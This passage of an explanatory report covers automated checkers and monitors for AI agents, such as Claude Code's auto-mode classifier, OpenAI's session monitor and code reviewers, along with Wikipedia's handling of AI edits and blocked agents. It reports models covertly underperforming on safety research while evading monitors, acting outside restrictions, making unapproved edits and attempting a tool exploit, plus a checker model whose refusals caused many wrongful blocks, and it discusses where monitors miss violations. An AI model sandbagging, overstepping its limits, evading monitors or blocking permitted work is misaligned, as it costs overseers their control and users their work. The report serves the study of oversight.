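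The high miss rates in the original test show a drawback of replacing the user with a checker, though they don't mean that the checkers ignored clear rules. A user who reads a request to delete a colleague's files may know they didn't intend that, while a checker has to infer it. Yang and colleagues tested only complete statements taken from the answer key, but real owners may leave out permissions or state them wrongly.

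A more capable checker wasn't a reliable solution. Replacing Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5 reduced missed violations from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the new model refused to give a verdict in the second step, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134. Results also varied between runs, with Claude Code's usual checker missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 violations in three runs, so an auditor should repeat each test.

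Developers also have to choose how much a checker reads. Claude Code's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This makes it harder for an agent or a malicious web page to influence the decision. But a command to cancel job 4711 doesn't show whose job it is. In one test run on several models, with the permissions stated, checkers missed 60% of wrongful job cancellations when they couldn't see the results of earlier commands and 4% when they could.

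BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an earlier test of Claude Code in which auto mode let through 115 of 142 violations and blocked 22 of 111 permitted actions. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed violations never reached the classifier, because auto mode doesn't check those types of action. A miss rate measured only on checked actions would exclude these 51.

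### Monitoring whole sessions and finished code

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused internal use of a model that had acted outside its restrictions during long tasks. Before restoring access, it added a monitor that follows the whole session, to catch steps that look acceptable individually but cause harm together. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

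OpenAI recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more violations. It judged the missed violations minor but gave no miss rate or false positive rate. It described the first version as deliberately conservative and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that its monitors mostly missed a model doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

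Other systems review code after an agent has written it. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that Meta's automatic reviewer examined more than 535,000 code changes and put more than 331,000 into use. Those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. The system takes risk into account, so people presumably reviewed the harder cases. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the software is the better reviewer.

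OpenAI's code reviewer also comments on proposed changes. ZenML reports that OpenAI accepted missing more problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, to keep developers' trust, and that OpenAI's own developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. Some of the remaining comments may also have been correct, since developers can ignore good advice.

### AI agents and AI-written edits on Wikipedia

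The user of a coding agent generally wants both the agent and its checker to work well, but Wikipedia has to deal with agents whose owners it may not know. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that the English edition adopted a rule on 20 March 2026 against using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Editors may still use the models to suggest improvements to their own writing if they check the suggestions and the model adds no content.

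The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that editors voted 208 to 108 in February to ban AI-written text from discussion pages as well as articles, and that repeat offenders could face permanent blocks.

Editors can't always tell who or what wrote a passage, so English Wikipedia's policy requires more evidence than writing style for a sanction, according to Information Age. This protection may not always work. In the online discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, someone who has edited Wikipedia for 16 years says they were wrongly accused of adding AI-written text and had two formal complaints rejected. This single account doesn't show how common such accusations are.

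Under Wikipedia's guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, once editors have established that someone has a history of using AI, they can remove a series of that person's edits without checking each one. The edits must fit the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-written. If the person has been blocked, editors must first allow time for an appeal, usually about a week. They should also link to the discussion that justifies the removal.

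This saves volunteers a lot of work, but it will sometimes remove good edits. Any editor who objects can restore the text, but they have to check it and its sources first, and they then become responsible for it.

Blocked Wikipedia accounts can usually still object on their own discussion page. Editors withdrew this access from an agent they had blocked in March 2026 after it used the page to complain about one of them, The Wikipedian reports. The editors had struggled to verify the name of the agent's operator, who later called the ban an "overreaction" in comments to 404 Media quoted by Gizmodo.

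A block on one site doesn't restrict an agent elsewhere unless the sites share information. The agent later complained on the social network MoltBook. There is little evidence about how MoltBook moderates agents, so Wikipedia remains the better-documented example.

Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which owns Wikipedia, found that AI agents had made unapproved edits, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and generated heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. The Foundation believes that OpenAI ran the agents, but had to investigate this itself. It published its findings in October.

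Some agents identify themselves to websites. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes the labels its Claude services send when they visit a site. A website's operator can use such a label to identify the developer, but not the customer who gave the agent its task.

### Who can correct a wrongful block

Developers of coding agents disclose more about missed violations than YouTube or Meta do, but their figures come mostly from tests they designed themselves.

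| System | Error figures from its operator | How to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| ClueBot NG | False positive rate and catch rate | Repeat the edit or report the error |
| Content ID | Dispute rate and success rate | Dispute the claim with the company that made it |
| Meta's moderation | Precision | Appeal to Meta, then sometimes to an outside body |
| Claude Code's auto mode | False positive rate and miss rate | Give permission or leave auto mode |
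| Codex's reviewer | Approval rate and catch rate | Approve one retry |
| OpenAI's session monitor | None in its July 2026 account | Resume the session |
| Wikipedia's removal of AI-written edits | None in the guideline | Check the text and restore it |

Responsibility for a wrongful block by Claude Code or Codex is less clear than for a mistake by an approved Wikipedia bot. The developer supplies the checker and its default rules, but the user or employer can change some of those rules. An employee who loses work may have no control over the policy. In Codex, the employer's rules take priority over the employee's.

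Still, an owner who is affected by both kinds of error can switch to another arrangement, and many users do. According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off, so the company has a strong reason to avoid unnecessary blocks.

A marketplace can't safely give agents' owners the same power to approve blocked actions, because a dishonest seller would use it to approve fraud. A wrongly blocked seller therefore has to persuade the marketplace or someone with authority over it, and loses business while waiting. A false positive rate that is only a nuisance in Claude Code could do serious damage in a marketplace.
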